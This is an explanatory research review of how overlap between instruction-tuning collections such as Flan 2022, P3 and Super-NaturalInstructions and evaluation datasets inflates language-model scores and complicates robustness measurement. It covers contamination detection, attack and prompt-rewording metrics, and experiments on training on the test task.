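# Overlap between instruction-tuning data and evaluation tasks, and its effect on language model robustness

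## What do task overlap and robustness mean for an instruction-tuned model?

A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it from the web. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing documents but less good at doing what a user asks. *Instruction tuning* is further training meant to close that gap. Developers write many tasks as natural-language instructions, each with an input and the right answer, and train the model to give those answers. Researchers then test the tuned model, often on public datasets from the same pool that supplied the tuning tasks. This overlap can inflate scores. It may also affect the model's *robustness*, which is how well it copes when somebody alters the question. In a 2024 experiment, attacks on film reviews succeeded more often against the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5 than against T5, the pretrained model behind it, and the experimenters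 attributed this to Flan-T5's familiarity with the task. Judging that explanation requires being clear about what "familiar" means and what counts as a successful attack.

### A film review as a training example

An instruction-tuning example for sentiment classification might consist of an instruction ("Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?"), a review (here an invented one, "The plot creaks, but the two leads kept me in my seat to the end."), and the answer "positive". The instruction comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* by Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), who converted 62 public datasets into this form and used them to tune a 137-billion-parameter model called FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one.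 For classification tasks, they also appended the list of permitted answers, because a model that answers in free text can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

A model can therefore learn several things from one such example: the review and its verdict, what praise usually sounds like, the habit of choosing from a list, and the phrasing of the question. A later test may share any of these with the tuning data.

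### Degrees of overlap

If the review about the creaking plot appears in a test set, the tuning data could overlap with that test set in at least six ways.

| Degree of overlap | What the tuning data contains | Usual standing |
|---|---|---|
| Same test item | The review itself, with the answer "positive" | Contamination |
| Semantic duplicate | "A creaky story, though both lead performances held me to the last minute", with the answer "positive" | Contamination, though many filters miss it |
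| Same dataset's training split | Other film reviews that the dataset's makers set aside for training | Ordinary practice |
| Same task, another dataset | Restaurant reviews with positive or negative labels | Ordinary practice |
| Same answer format | News stories with a list of topics to choose from | Ordinary practice |
| Same instruction wording | The evaluator's exact question, attached to other texts | Ordinary practice |

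The types of overlap are ordered roughly from closest to loosest, but a closer type doesn't always include the looser ones. A training collection can use the evaluator's wording with restaurant reviews, or contain the test item without that wording.

Test items should not appear in training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* defines test set contamination as the inclusion of benchmarks in pretraining data, and the same objection applies to tuning data. Overlap can also be partial. Wei and colleagues searched their pretraining corpus for runs of roughly 13 words that also occurred in their test sets, and found that almost all of SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, overlapped. Usually only the background passage matched; question and answer both appeared for 5 of 11,153 items. They concluded that the model had gained background information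 rather than answers, which seems fair for reading passages. The same reasoning is less reassuring for film reviews, because a review copied from the web may include its star rating, which can give away the answer.

Semantic duplicates are harder to identify. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use the term for a training example that is worded differently from a test item but has the same underlying logic, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The definition fits programming problems best. In one of their pairs, the test question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training corpus contains a differently written function that does this. A film review has no algorithm, so the nearest equivalent is a paraphrase with the same verdict. How loose a paraphrase can be before it counts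 as a different review is a judgement call. Filters that look for shared strings catch few semantic duplicates. None of the methods that Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had confirmed. Some newer checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items that combined exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of content.

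Most developers would call the remaining degrees of overlap training, since a training split exists to be trained on. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced that phrase for the use of knowledge about an evaluation task at training time, which they say is "not a malpractice". Their examples include putting question-answering templates into the pretraining data and choosing the pretraining mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. But they argue that the practice confounds comparisons between models, and one of their experiments shows how little overlap this takes. Evaluators commonly score models on two question sets, ARC and HellaSwag, by the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Scored that way, newer models showed no sign of an unfair advantage over older ones of equal pretraining compute. When the researchers rewrote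 the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models pulled ahead. Practice with the multiple-choice format can account for this change, which memory of the questions cannot easily explain.

Researchers also disagree about when a task counts as *unseen*. On the looser view, a task is unseen if the test's own dataset was left out of the tuning data, so film reviews would be unseen for a model tuned on restaurant reviews. Wei and colleagues were stricter. They grouped their datasets into clusters by type of task and called a dataset unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster. To test on film reviews, they removed every sentiment dataset from the tuning data, although some film-review text remained as material for summarization. A *familiar* or *seen* task is one for which the model saw training examples during instruction tuning. Practice with the answer format alone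 does not make a task familiar in this sense.

Under the strict rule, FLAN averaged 92.6% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, without having seen a sentiment dataset in tuning. The untuned model scored 51.0%, about chance, but reached 92.3% when its prompt included five worked examples. It could apparently already classify the reviews, and mainly failed to answer correctly when asked without examples. A gap between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version may therefore have nothing to do with familiarity with the task.

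### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the test changes. The change may be in the input text, the wording of the instruction, or the source of the questions.

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model err, while trying to leave the meaning alone. For the film review this could be a typing error ("the plot craeks") or a meaningless link at the end. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, give a case of the latter kind: with a stray link after it, the dismissive sentence "holden caulfield did it better" came out as positive from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. Formally, if $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the right answer and $\ell$ a measure of error, adversarial robustness concerns the worst that a small change $\delta$ can do:

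$$\max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \ell\,[f(x+\delta),\, y]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ makes sense for images, where an attacker can add noise too faint to see. Text has no such natural scale, and alterations meant to preserve the meaning sometimes damage it. The same test set labels "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" as positive. Both OpenAI models classified it as negative, and they were not clearly wrong.

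In the second kind, the review stays the same and the question changes, say to "Did the critic like this film?" *Towards Building a Robust Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Model* (2024) makes the same distinction, separating "prompt robustness" from "task robustness" by where the change occurs. The rewording may be hostile or innocent. *PromptRobust* (2023) applies adversarial attacks to instructions, whereas *Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much scores rise or fall under paraphrases, typing errors and added personas. A model's *instruction sensitivity* is how much its score varies when the same task is worded differently, and it can differ greatly between tasks for the same model. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues report a spread of 0.4 points around 94.1% over seven wordings on IMDB film reviews. On CommitmentBank, where the model must decide whether one statement follows from another,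 the spread was 14.7 points around 64.1% over ten wordings, though that test has only 56 items.

*Distribution shift* occurs when test questions come from a different source than the training data, without any attacker altering them, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on kettle reviews. Robustness to it is usually defined by the average error over many possible data sources, whereas adversarial robustness is defined by the worst-case error near a single input. Overlap makes robustness to distribution shift hard to test, because data is shifted only relative to what the model has already seen. Wang and colleagues could not use an existing benchmark, since ChatGPT might have trained on the datasets behind it. They instead used a dataset of product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart, released in 2022, but acknowledged that product reviews are so common online that these might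 not be a shift either.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. In the same experiments, DeBERTa-L, a comparatively small model, did worst of ten on the altered film-review sentences, with a reported failure rate of 66.9%, which is worse than chance. On the Flipkart reviews, it tied with ChatGPT for the best score. Both tests involve classifying sentiment, and both are small (148 sentences and 331 reviews), but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling alone. Similarly, a model trained thousands of times on a single question could handle misspelled reviews well but do poorly when the question is new.

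### Measuring a fall

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered items that a model answers correctly, and *accuracy under attack* is the share it answers correctly after the attacker has done his work. The *attack success rate* (ASR) leaves out whatever the model got wrong to begin with:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{items right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{items right before the attack}}$$

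If the attacker leaves the initially wrong items alone, so that they stay wrong, this equals one minus accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. For altered instructions, *PromptRobust* introduced the *performance drop rate* (PDR):

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}$$

PDR divides the drop by the baseline score because models and datasets start from different baselines, which makes raw drops hard to compare. It resembles ASR, but compares two totals instead of tracking individual items. Unlike ASR, PDR can be negative, which happens when an altered instruction makes more wrong answers right than right answers wrong.

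ASR can refer to different measures. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it as a key metric both for adversarial text and for JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get forbidden output from a model, where "success" means that the model complied. Wang and colleagues define ASR roughly as above, but most of their figures fit a plain error rate over all altered items. For instance, ChatGPT's 39.9% on film-review sentences matches 59 errors in 148. If they did calculate it that way, a sentence that the model would have misjudged even without the alteration counts as a successful attack.

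The choice of metric can determine which model looks more fragile. Suppose two hypothetical models each judge 100 film reviews. Model A judges 80 correctly before an attack and 40 after it, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 40/80, or 50%. Model B falls from 95 to 45, so its ASR is 50/95, or 52.6%. Model B is the better choice under attack because it judges five more reviews correctly, but a ranking by ASR would put Model A first.

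B's higher ASR also doesn't mean that B is easier to mislead on a given review. Suppose B correctly classifies all 80 reviews that A does, plus 15 harder ones, and the attack flips 38 of the shared 80 and 12 of the extra 15, for the same total of 50. B has then lost fewer of the shared reviews than A (38 against 40), and its ASR is higher only because it started with more borderline correct answers. Comparing the models only on the reviews that both classified correctly before the attack would remove the problem.

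This is a concern for familiar tasks, because training on a task is likely to give a model extra right answers. The risk is especially high for sentiment analysis, because models usually score highly on it, as Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Weak models cause the opposite problem. A model that guesses between "positive" and "negative" scores about 50% whatever the instruction, so its PDR is near zero and it looks perfectly robust. *PromptRobust* excluded models that did poorly on unaltered prompts.

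### The question

The *familiarity effect* is the change in robustness on a task that comes from having trained on that task, all else equal. The cleanest way to measure it would be to tune two copies of one pretrained model on the same collection in the same format, except that one copy gets labelled film reviews where the other gets examples of an unrelated task. Both copies would be tested on the same misspelled reviews, reworded questions and reviews of kettles. The copy trained on film reviews would probably start with higher clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack and its ASR could both shift for that reason alone. The open question is whether training on a task changes a model's robustness on that task beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

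## Which evaluation tasks are already in the instruction-tuning collections?

Flan-T5's tuning data contains most of the datasets that researchers use to test robustness, because its developers and those researchers drew on the same public, labelled datasets. For other model families, the overlap depends mainly on how the developers got their data. Developers who converted named datasets left a list that anyone can check, while those who gathered instructions from chatbots usually did not.

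### Collections made from named datasets

For the FLAN 2021 collection, Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. Their results cover many of the datasets that later appear in robustness tests:

- IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment
- MRPC and QQP for deciding whether two sentences mean the same
- MNLI, QNLI, RTE and ANLI for natural language inference, which usually means deciding whether one statement follows from another
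- SQuAD for reading comprehension
- several WMT sets for translation

They used at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset, so that the largest did not crowd out the rest.

The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) appeared a month later and supplied the training data for the T0 model family. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023) counts 62 tasks and 12 million examples in P3. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) lists 39 training tasks and 11 test tasks for T0. Such differences are common because each group defines a task differently, and Longpre and colleagues describe their counts as estimates.

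Super-NaturalInstructions is much larger, with 1,613 tasks by the same count. Each comes with a written definition and worked examples, some of them deliberately wrong. One text can be used for several tasks. In an illustration from Kung and Peng, the text is "Jack played basketball after school" and the question is how long he played. One task is to judge whether the sentence answers the question, another is to identify what type of question about time it is, and a third is to answer it. A model could therefore have seen a test's text many times without having practised the test's task.

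The Flan 2022 collection, used to train Flan-T5, combines all 62 FLAN 2021 tasks, all 62 P3 tasks and 1,556 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, according to Longpre and colleagues. Some added reasoning, dialogue and programming data bring the total to 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples. Flan-T5's training data therefore includes every dataset in the list above. The collection also reverses many tasks, as FLAN 2021 did.

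Two models trained on the same task from the collection may differ in how well they have learned it. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of several sizes on random subsets of the collection, from 8 tasks up to the full set. Every subset included the same eight tasks, which they used for testing. Scores on those eight peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less.

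### What T5 had seen before instruction tuning

T5, the usual "before" model in comparisons with Flan-T5, has more than one version. The original release reportedly mixed labelled tasks into its pretraining, including those of GLUE, a benchmark suite that contains SST-2, MRPC, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. A later version, T5 1.1, was reportedly trained only on unlabelled web text. Flan-T5 appears to descend from T5 1.1. Longpre and colleagues started from T5-LM, a variant of T5 that was trained further to continue text and was reportedly built on T5 1.1.

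Published scores can't be used to distinguish a T5 version whose pretraining included an evaluation dataset from one whose pretraining didn't. Wei and colleagues quote a supervised T5 result of 97.5% on SST-2, for example, but a model fine-tuned on a dataset will do well on it either way. An experiment that compares "T5" with Flan-T5 on film reviews therefore needs to specify the T5 version. If it used the original release, both models had probably been trained on sentiment classification, and the comparison would be between different amounts of training on the task.

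### Chat-style data

Alpaca and Vicuna are chat models from 2023. Kung and Peng count 52,000 instructions in Alpaca's tuning data and 70,000 in Vicuna's. OpenAI's models wrote most of the answers. The data has no clear task boundaries, so there is no list of datasets to check. Longpre and colleagues had the same problem with Self-Instruct, an earlier set of 82,000 machine-generated examples. Their survey lists the number of tasks each collection shares with Flan 2022, and the entry for Self-Instruct is "Unknown".

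Some overlap is nonetheless visible. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) manually searched the instructions in three collections for general question-answering and classification wordings. They collected 20 for multiple-choice questions, 20 for sorting texts into several categories and 11 for yes-or-no decisions from Alpaca; 50, 35 and 18 from Flan 2022; and 13, 8 and 7 from P3. Alpaca therefore includes classification tasks, but these counts do not show whether any of the classified texts came from IMDB or SST-2.

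A large improvement in score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has been tuned on similar tasks. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca on classification tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, on which it had not been tuned. It got 45.1% exactly right, against 4.4% for LLaMA, the pretrained model it was built from. Picking at random from the permitted labels would have scored 42.6%, so learning to answer with a permitted label could explain nearly all of the improvement.

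### Coverage by model family

The table gives the closest known overlap between each family's training data and the datasets used in robustness tests. "Same dataset" normally means the family was trained on the dataset's training split, not its test questions. "Same task" means the family was trained on that type of task, but there is no evidence that it was trained on the dataset itself. An asterisk marks an entry that is commonly reported but not confirmed against a published task list.

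| Test data | Original T5 | FLAN 2021 | Flan 2022 (Flan-T5) | T0++ | Alpaca and Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Same task* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Same dataset | Unknown |
| SST-2 | Same dataset* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Same task | Unknown |
| MRPC, QQP | Same dataset* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Same dataset* | Unknown |
| MNLI, QNLI, RTE | Same dataset* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Absent* | Unknown |
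| ANLI | Same task* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Absent* | Unknown |
| AG News (news topics) | Absent* | Same dataset, for summarization* | Same dataset* | Same dataset* | Unknown |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | Absent* | Absent* | Same dataset* | Same dataset* | Unknown |
| SQuAD | Same dataset* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Same dataset* | Unknown |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Absent* | Same task | Same task | Same task | Unknown |
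| WMT translation | Same dataset* | Same dataset | Same dataset | Absent* | Unknown |
| Mathematics | Absent* | Same task* | Same task* | Absent* | Unknown |

Flan-T5's tuning data covers almost every task in the table, which leaves little for comparison. MMLU comes closest to an exception because Longpre and colleagues held it out, but the data includes many other multiple-choice questions. T0++, the most broadly trained of the three T0 versions, is more useful because it was reportedly tuned on sentiment and paraphrase datasets but not on natural language inference. However, these tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers, so a gap in robustness between them could have causes other than whether the model was tuned on the task.

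Comparing dataset names can also understate the overlap. SST-2 and the Rotten Tomatoes dataset draw their sentences from the same pool of review snippets, and T0's training data reportedly included Rotten Tomatoes. If so, T0++ may have been trained on some of the sentences in SST-2.

### Why held-out clusters do not protect released models

To test whether instruction tuning helps with tasks missing from the tuning data, Wei and colleagues left out the entire task cluster they were evaluating. This required a separate FLAN model for each cluster, for example one tuned on everything except inference and another on everything except translation, so the published results come from several models.

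Some clusters were so similar that holding out only the one being tested was not enough. Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases is much like deciding whether each follows from the other, so the researchers removed the paraphrase datasets from training when they tested inference, and vice versa. They also removed both ordinary reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning when testing a cluster that combined the two. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective. A different grouping could change which tasks count as unseen.

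Holding out a task cluster keeps it unseen only for the model trained in that experiment. Once developers know that the method works, they have good reason to train the model they release on all the data, because more tasks generally make it better. Longpre and colleagues label eight of Flan-T5's evaluation tasks "held-in", four of question answering and four of natural language inference, and reserve the term "held-out" for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks. Natural language inference was an unseen cluster for the FLAN model that Wei and colleagues tested on it in 2021, but Flan-T5 was trained on it, so the earlier paper's label "unseen" does not apply to Flan-T5.

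### Strong and weak contamination

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models and listed every case they knew of in which a model had already been exposed to the test data. They call contamination *strong* when the model had extensive exposure to data from the same distribution as the test, and *weak* when it was exposed to only a small fraction of such data.

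HELM defines "contamination" more broadly than usual. It counts training on a dataset's own training split, which is ordinary practice, as strong contamination. Liang and colleagues explain that they disregard intent because they care whether a test still supports the claim that a model can do a task from a handful of examples, and deliberate training undermines that claim as much as accidental training does. On this basis they rate T0++ as strongly contaminated on six datasets, including IMDB, BoolQ and HellaSwag. The IMDB rating doesn't imply that T0++ had seen the test reviews.

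HELM's "strong" and "weak" ratings describe the amount of exposure, not the quality of the evidence for it. For T0++, HELM relies on the developers' account of how they built the training data. It rates OpenAI's davinci model as weakly contaminated on BoolQ, HellaSwag and several others, based on OpenAI's search for matching text in the pretraining corpus. HELM gives text-davinci-002 the same ratings because this instruction-tuned model derives from davinci. That is a reasonable inference about pretraining, but it doesn't show what OpenAI added during instruction tuning, which is the part that matters for task familiarity.

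### Searching for overlap

A published task list is the easiest evidence to use and the best for identifying which evaluation tasks are already in the instruction-tuning data. But it can't show whether a particular test question appears in the data under another name, so checking for that requires searching the text.

The standard method is to search for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. A text of $w$ words contains $w-n+1$ of them. In the search described earlier, Wei and colleagues used an $n$ of roughly 13 and flagged a test item if it had at least one match.

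The invented review from earlier, "The plot creaks, but the two leads kept me in my seat to the end," has 15 words and so three 13-grams: words 1 to 13, 2 to 14 and 3 to 15. If the training data contains an exact copy, all three match. All three include words 3 ("creaks") to 13 ("to"), so changing any one of these, such as "kept" to "held", removes every match. A full paraphrase is even harder to detect. The longest run of words that the review shares with "A creaky story, though both lead performances held me to the last minute" is "to the". To catch this pair, the search would have to flag any text containing "to the", which is nearly every text.

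A search for matching 13-grams also cannot find texts shorter than 13 words, such as the five-word SST-2 sentence "holden caulfield did it better".

N-gram matching also produces false alarms. Wei and colleagues found only 14 clean items out of 1,000 in the first round of ANLI, but nearly all the overlaps (97.3%) were in background passages, as with SQuADv2. More worryingly, they found both the question and its solution for 93 of 1,838 items in PIQA, a test of practical common sense. They published results only for datasets that had also been used to evaluate GPT-3. These include no sentiment or paraphrase datasets, so the results don't show whether film reviews overlap.

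*Embedding search* tries to compare meaning. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The paraphrase above should score high on this measure, but "The plot creaks, and the two leads sent me to sleep" might too, although it gives the opposite verdict on the same things. Whoever runs the search must choose a cut-off, and with a low one, many of the results will be texts that are only on the same subject.

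A language model can then judge whether knowing one text in each pair would give away the answer to the other. This handles the sleepy review better, but it takes a lot of computation. Comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 evaluation items, as in the 2026 example described earlier, requires judging about five million pairs. With Flan 2022's 15 million examples, there would be nearly 49 billion. It makes sense to run a faster search first and have the model judge only the closest matches, although this leaves out any duplicates the search missed.

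### Recent releases and closed models

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the tuning data for its open models, including the Tülu 3 mixture of 2024 and Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. Outsiders can search these collections directly instead of relying on a list of tasks. Tülu 3 reportedly includes a sample of Flan 2022, so some of the old classification datasets may still be in use. Because Olmo 3's training data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues were able to find semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in it.

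Newer tuning data often looks very different from the labelled film reviews in SST-2. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a model tuned on 2,852 recordings of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working through long computer tasks. The developers checked for overlap with benchmarks, but their check has two limits that would apply to any similar release. It covers only the data they added, not the data already used to train their starting model, Qwen3.5-27B. Their benchmarks also test coding, office work and general reasoning, so finding no overlap with them would be little evidence about SST-2. One release is also weak evidence about the field as a whole.

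Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew almost nothing about the training data of some of the models they tested. Developers of the leading closed models still do not publish lists of their tuning tasks, so outsiders can't tell which datasets were used, how many examples of each the model was trained on, or how the instructions were worded. If a developer reports having filtered its data, outsiders can't repeat the search with a better method.

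Researchers can reasonably assume that closed models were trained on datasets as old and widely copied as IMDB and SST-2. It is harder to find a task that these models were not trained on. A dataset created after a model's training ended guarantees new questions, but the model may have been trained on the same task with other data. Without at least one task known to be absent from a closed model's training, a robustness test cannot compare tasks the model was trained on with tasks it was not.

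## How much does overlap raise test scores, and how far does the gain carry?

People who cannot see a model's training data can still estimate how much training on a task has raised its score. They can train every model on the same data for that task and see which score differences disappear. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Newer models scored much higher than older ones on two popular benchmarks, but this extra training removed nearly all of the difference.

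### Giving every model the same practice

The two benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, because around then developers, including those of Qwen, Gemma and Llama 3, began to report practices that could amount to training on the test task. The comparison had four steps:

1. Estimate the computation that went into pretraining each model, as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (word pieces) it read.
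2. Test every model, and work out how much better the newer ones do than older ones of equal compute.
3. Fine-tune every model on the same task data for three passes. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems.
4. Test every model again and repeat the comparison.

For steps 2 and 4 they fitted this equation:

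$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. The last term is noise.

Before the extra training, $\theta$ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was about half a point on each, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones, and some went from random guessing to a respectable score.

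Models with more compute still scored higher after the fine-tuning, and compute predicted their scores even better than before, so the fine-tuning did not erase the real differences between models. The researchers also deliberately produced the gap between newer and older models by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

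The same procedure on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models reduced the newer models' advantage from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU, and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. The starting gaps were a little smaller than for pretrained models, perhaps because instruction tuning usually includes some benchmark data.

The adjustment works less well when the practice doesn't match the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, it cut the advantage only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had little training in answering "F" or "G". When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the advantage fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The method alone therefore can't show whether a gap that remains after the adjustment reflects real progress or unsuitable practice data.

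### Format and knowledge

Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from being better at multiple choice. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, they had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag until the questions were changed to multiple choice, when they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the researchers scored MMLU by which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation, instead of asking it to pick a letter, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models apparently hadn't learned more of the answers than older models of equal compute.

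Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions also nearly closed the gap on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. So this gain carries over to other multiple-choice questions, but not when the same questions are put in a different format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can teach a model some mathematics as well as a way of answering, and most people would count the mathematics as a real ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues only want a fair comparison, so they don't need to separate the two. Judging how far the gain carries does require separating them, and the GSM8K result doesn't help much with that.

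Differences in how much models have practiced a test task can greatly affect comparisons between them. Giving every model the same practice changed MMLU rankings by an average of 4.8 places, and moved one model by 16. Before this practice, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so increasing model size seemed to bring no benefit. Afterward, Pythia improved with compute at about the same rate as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

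### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. MMLU seemed to fit this description, because older models scored near random guessing up to about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After training on 64,000 task examples, scores began to rise at $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 23 times less compute and the scale of Pythia's 410-million-parameter model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then fitted much better, explaining 95% of the variation instead of 63%. GSM8K showed the same pattern, though it took more examples and the final fit was looser.

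The jump in MMLU scores remains under the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives credit for assigning more probability to the right answer. This counts against an earlier explanation, that emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. More likely, small models already had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't do multiple choice. Emergence may still occur elsewhere, but a claim of it needs a check on whether the smaller models had any training on the task.

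### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Training data can include examples much closer to the test than general multiple-choice questions are. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3. They covered a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data used afterwards, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used embedding search to find candidate pairs, a language model to judge them, and a stronger model to check the pairs that the judge flagged.

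Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they tested from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Both results depend on checking many candidates per problem. The single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The true share for CodeForces could be higher than 75.9% because the search did not cover most of the pretraining data.

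But "semantic duplicate" includes several kinds of match here. When the researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, the largest group was different problems that the same algorithm solves, at 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Same-language paraphrases made up only 9.9% and 19.3%. In one MBPP pair, the test asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training text asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. These are the same problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a student who had solved one and then recognised the other would normally get credit for it. The second judge was also asked only whether the training text gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. The formal definition is stricter, because it asks whether learning to solve the training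 problem would be enough to solve the test problem. The 75.9% therefore measures how often the training data covers the idea behind a question, and shouldn't be read as the share of questions that leaked.

This breadth also makes it less surprising that standard filters fail, since a filter that looks for shared wording cannot be expected to recognise a shared algorithm. No single method exceeded the 6.5% mentioned earlier, and combined, they removed only 10.87% of the confirmed duplicates for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

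The search also turned up plain test-item contamination. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's final stage of training. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark into halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on the original questions from both. Most of these duplicates were synthetic. For the murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark, for example, the researchers kept the logic that identifies the killer and generated a new story around it. In some duplicates, they also changed the evidence about the innocent suspect. A stronger model,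 Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the reasoning for the training examples.

They made two comparisons. One was with fine-tuning on the real training texts that had the most similar embeddings but weren't duplicates. The other was with a control benchmark meant to test a related skill. The controls were TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, for MuSR; ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for ZebraLogic; and HumanEval, another programming benchmark, for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent. Before fine-tuning, every item counts as unseen.

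| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar text from instruction data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
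| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar text from instruction data | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar text from instruction data | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points both on mysteries it had trained on and on mysteries it hadn't. For the unseen mysteries, the training examples were other mysteries from the same generator, with the same structure and a choice between two suspects, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. The model had learned how to solve this kind of puzzle, and it made no difference whether it trained on exact copies or rewritten ones.

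Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy, more so on the seen half, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that these differed too much from the real test. The "unseen" half was also contaminated, because the model had already trained on about half of the benchmark. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the other, which looks like memorization. Semantic duplicates raised it more evenly, by 8.7 and 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on unseen problems could be partly luck.

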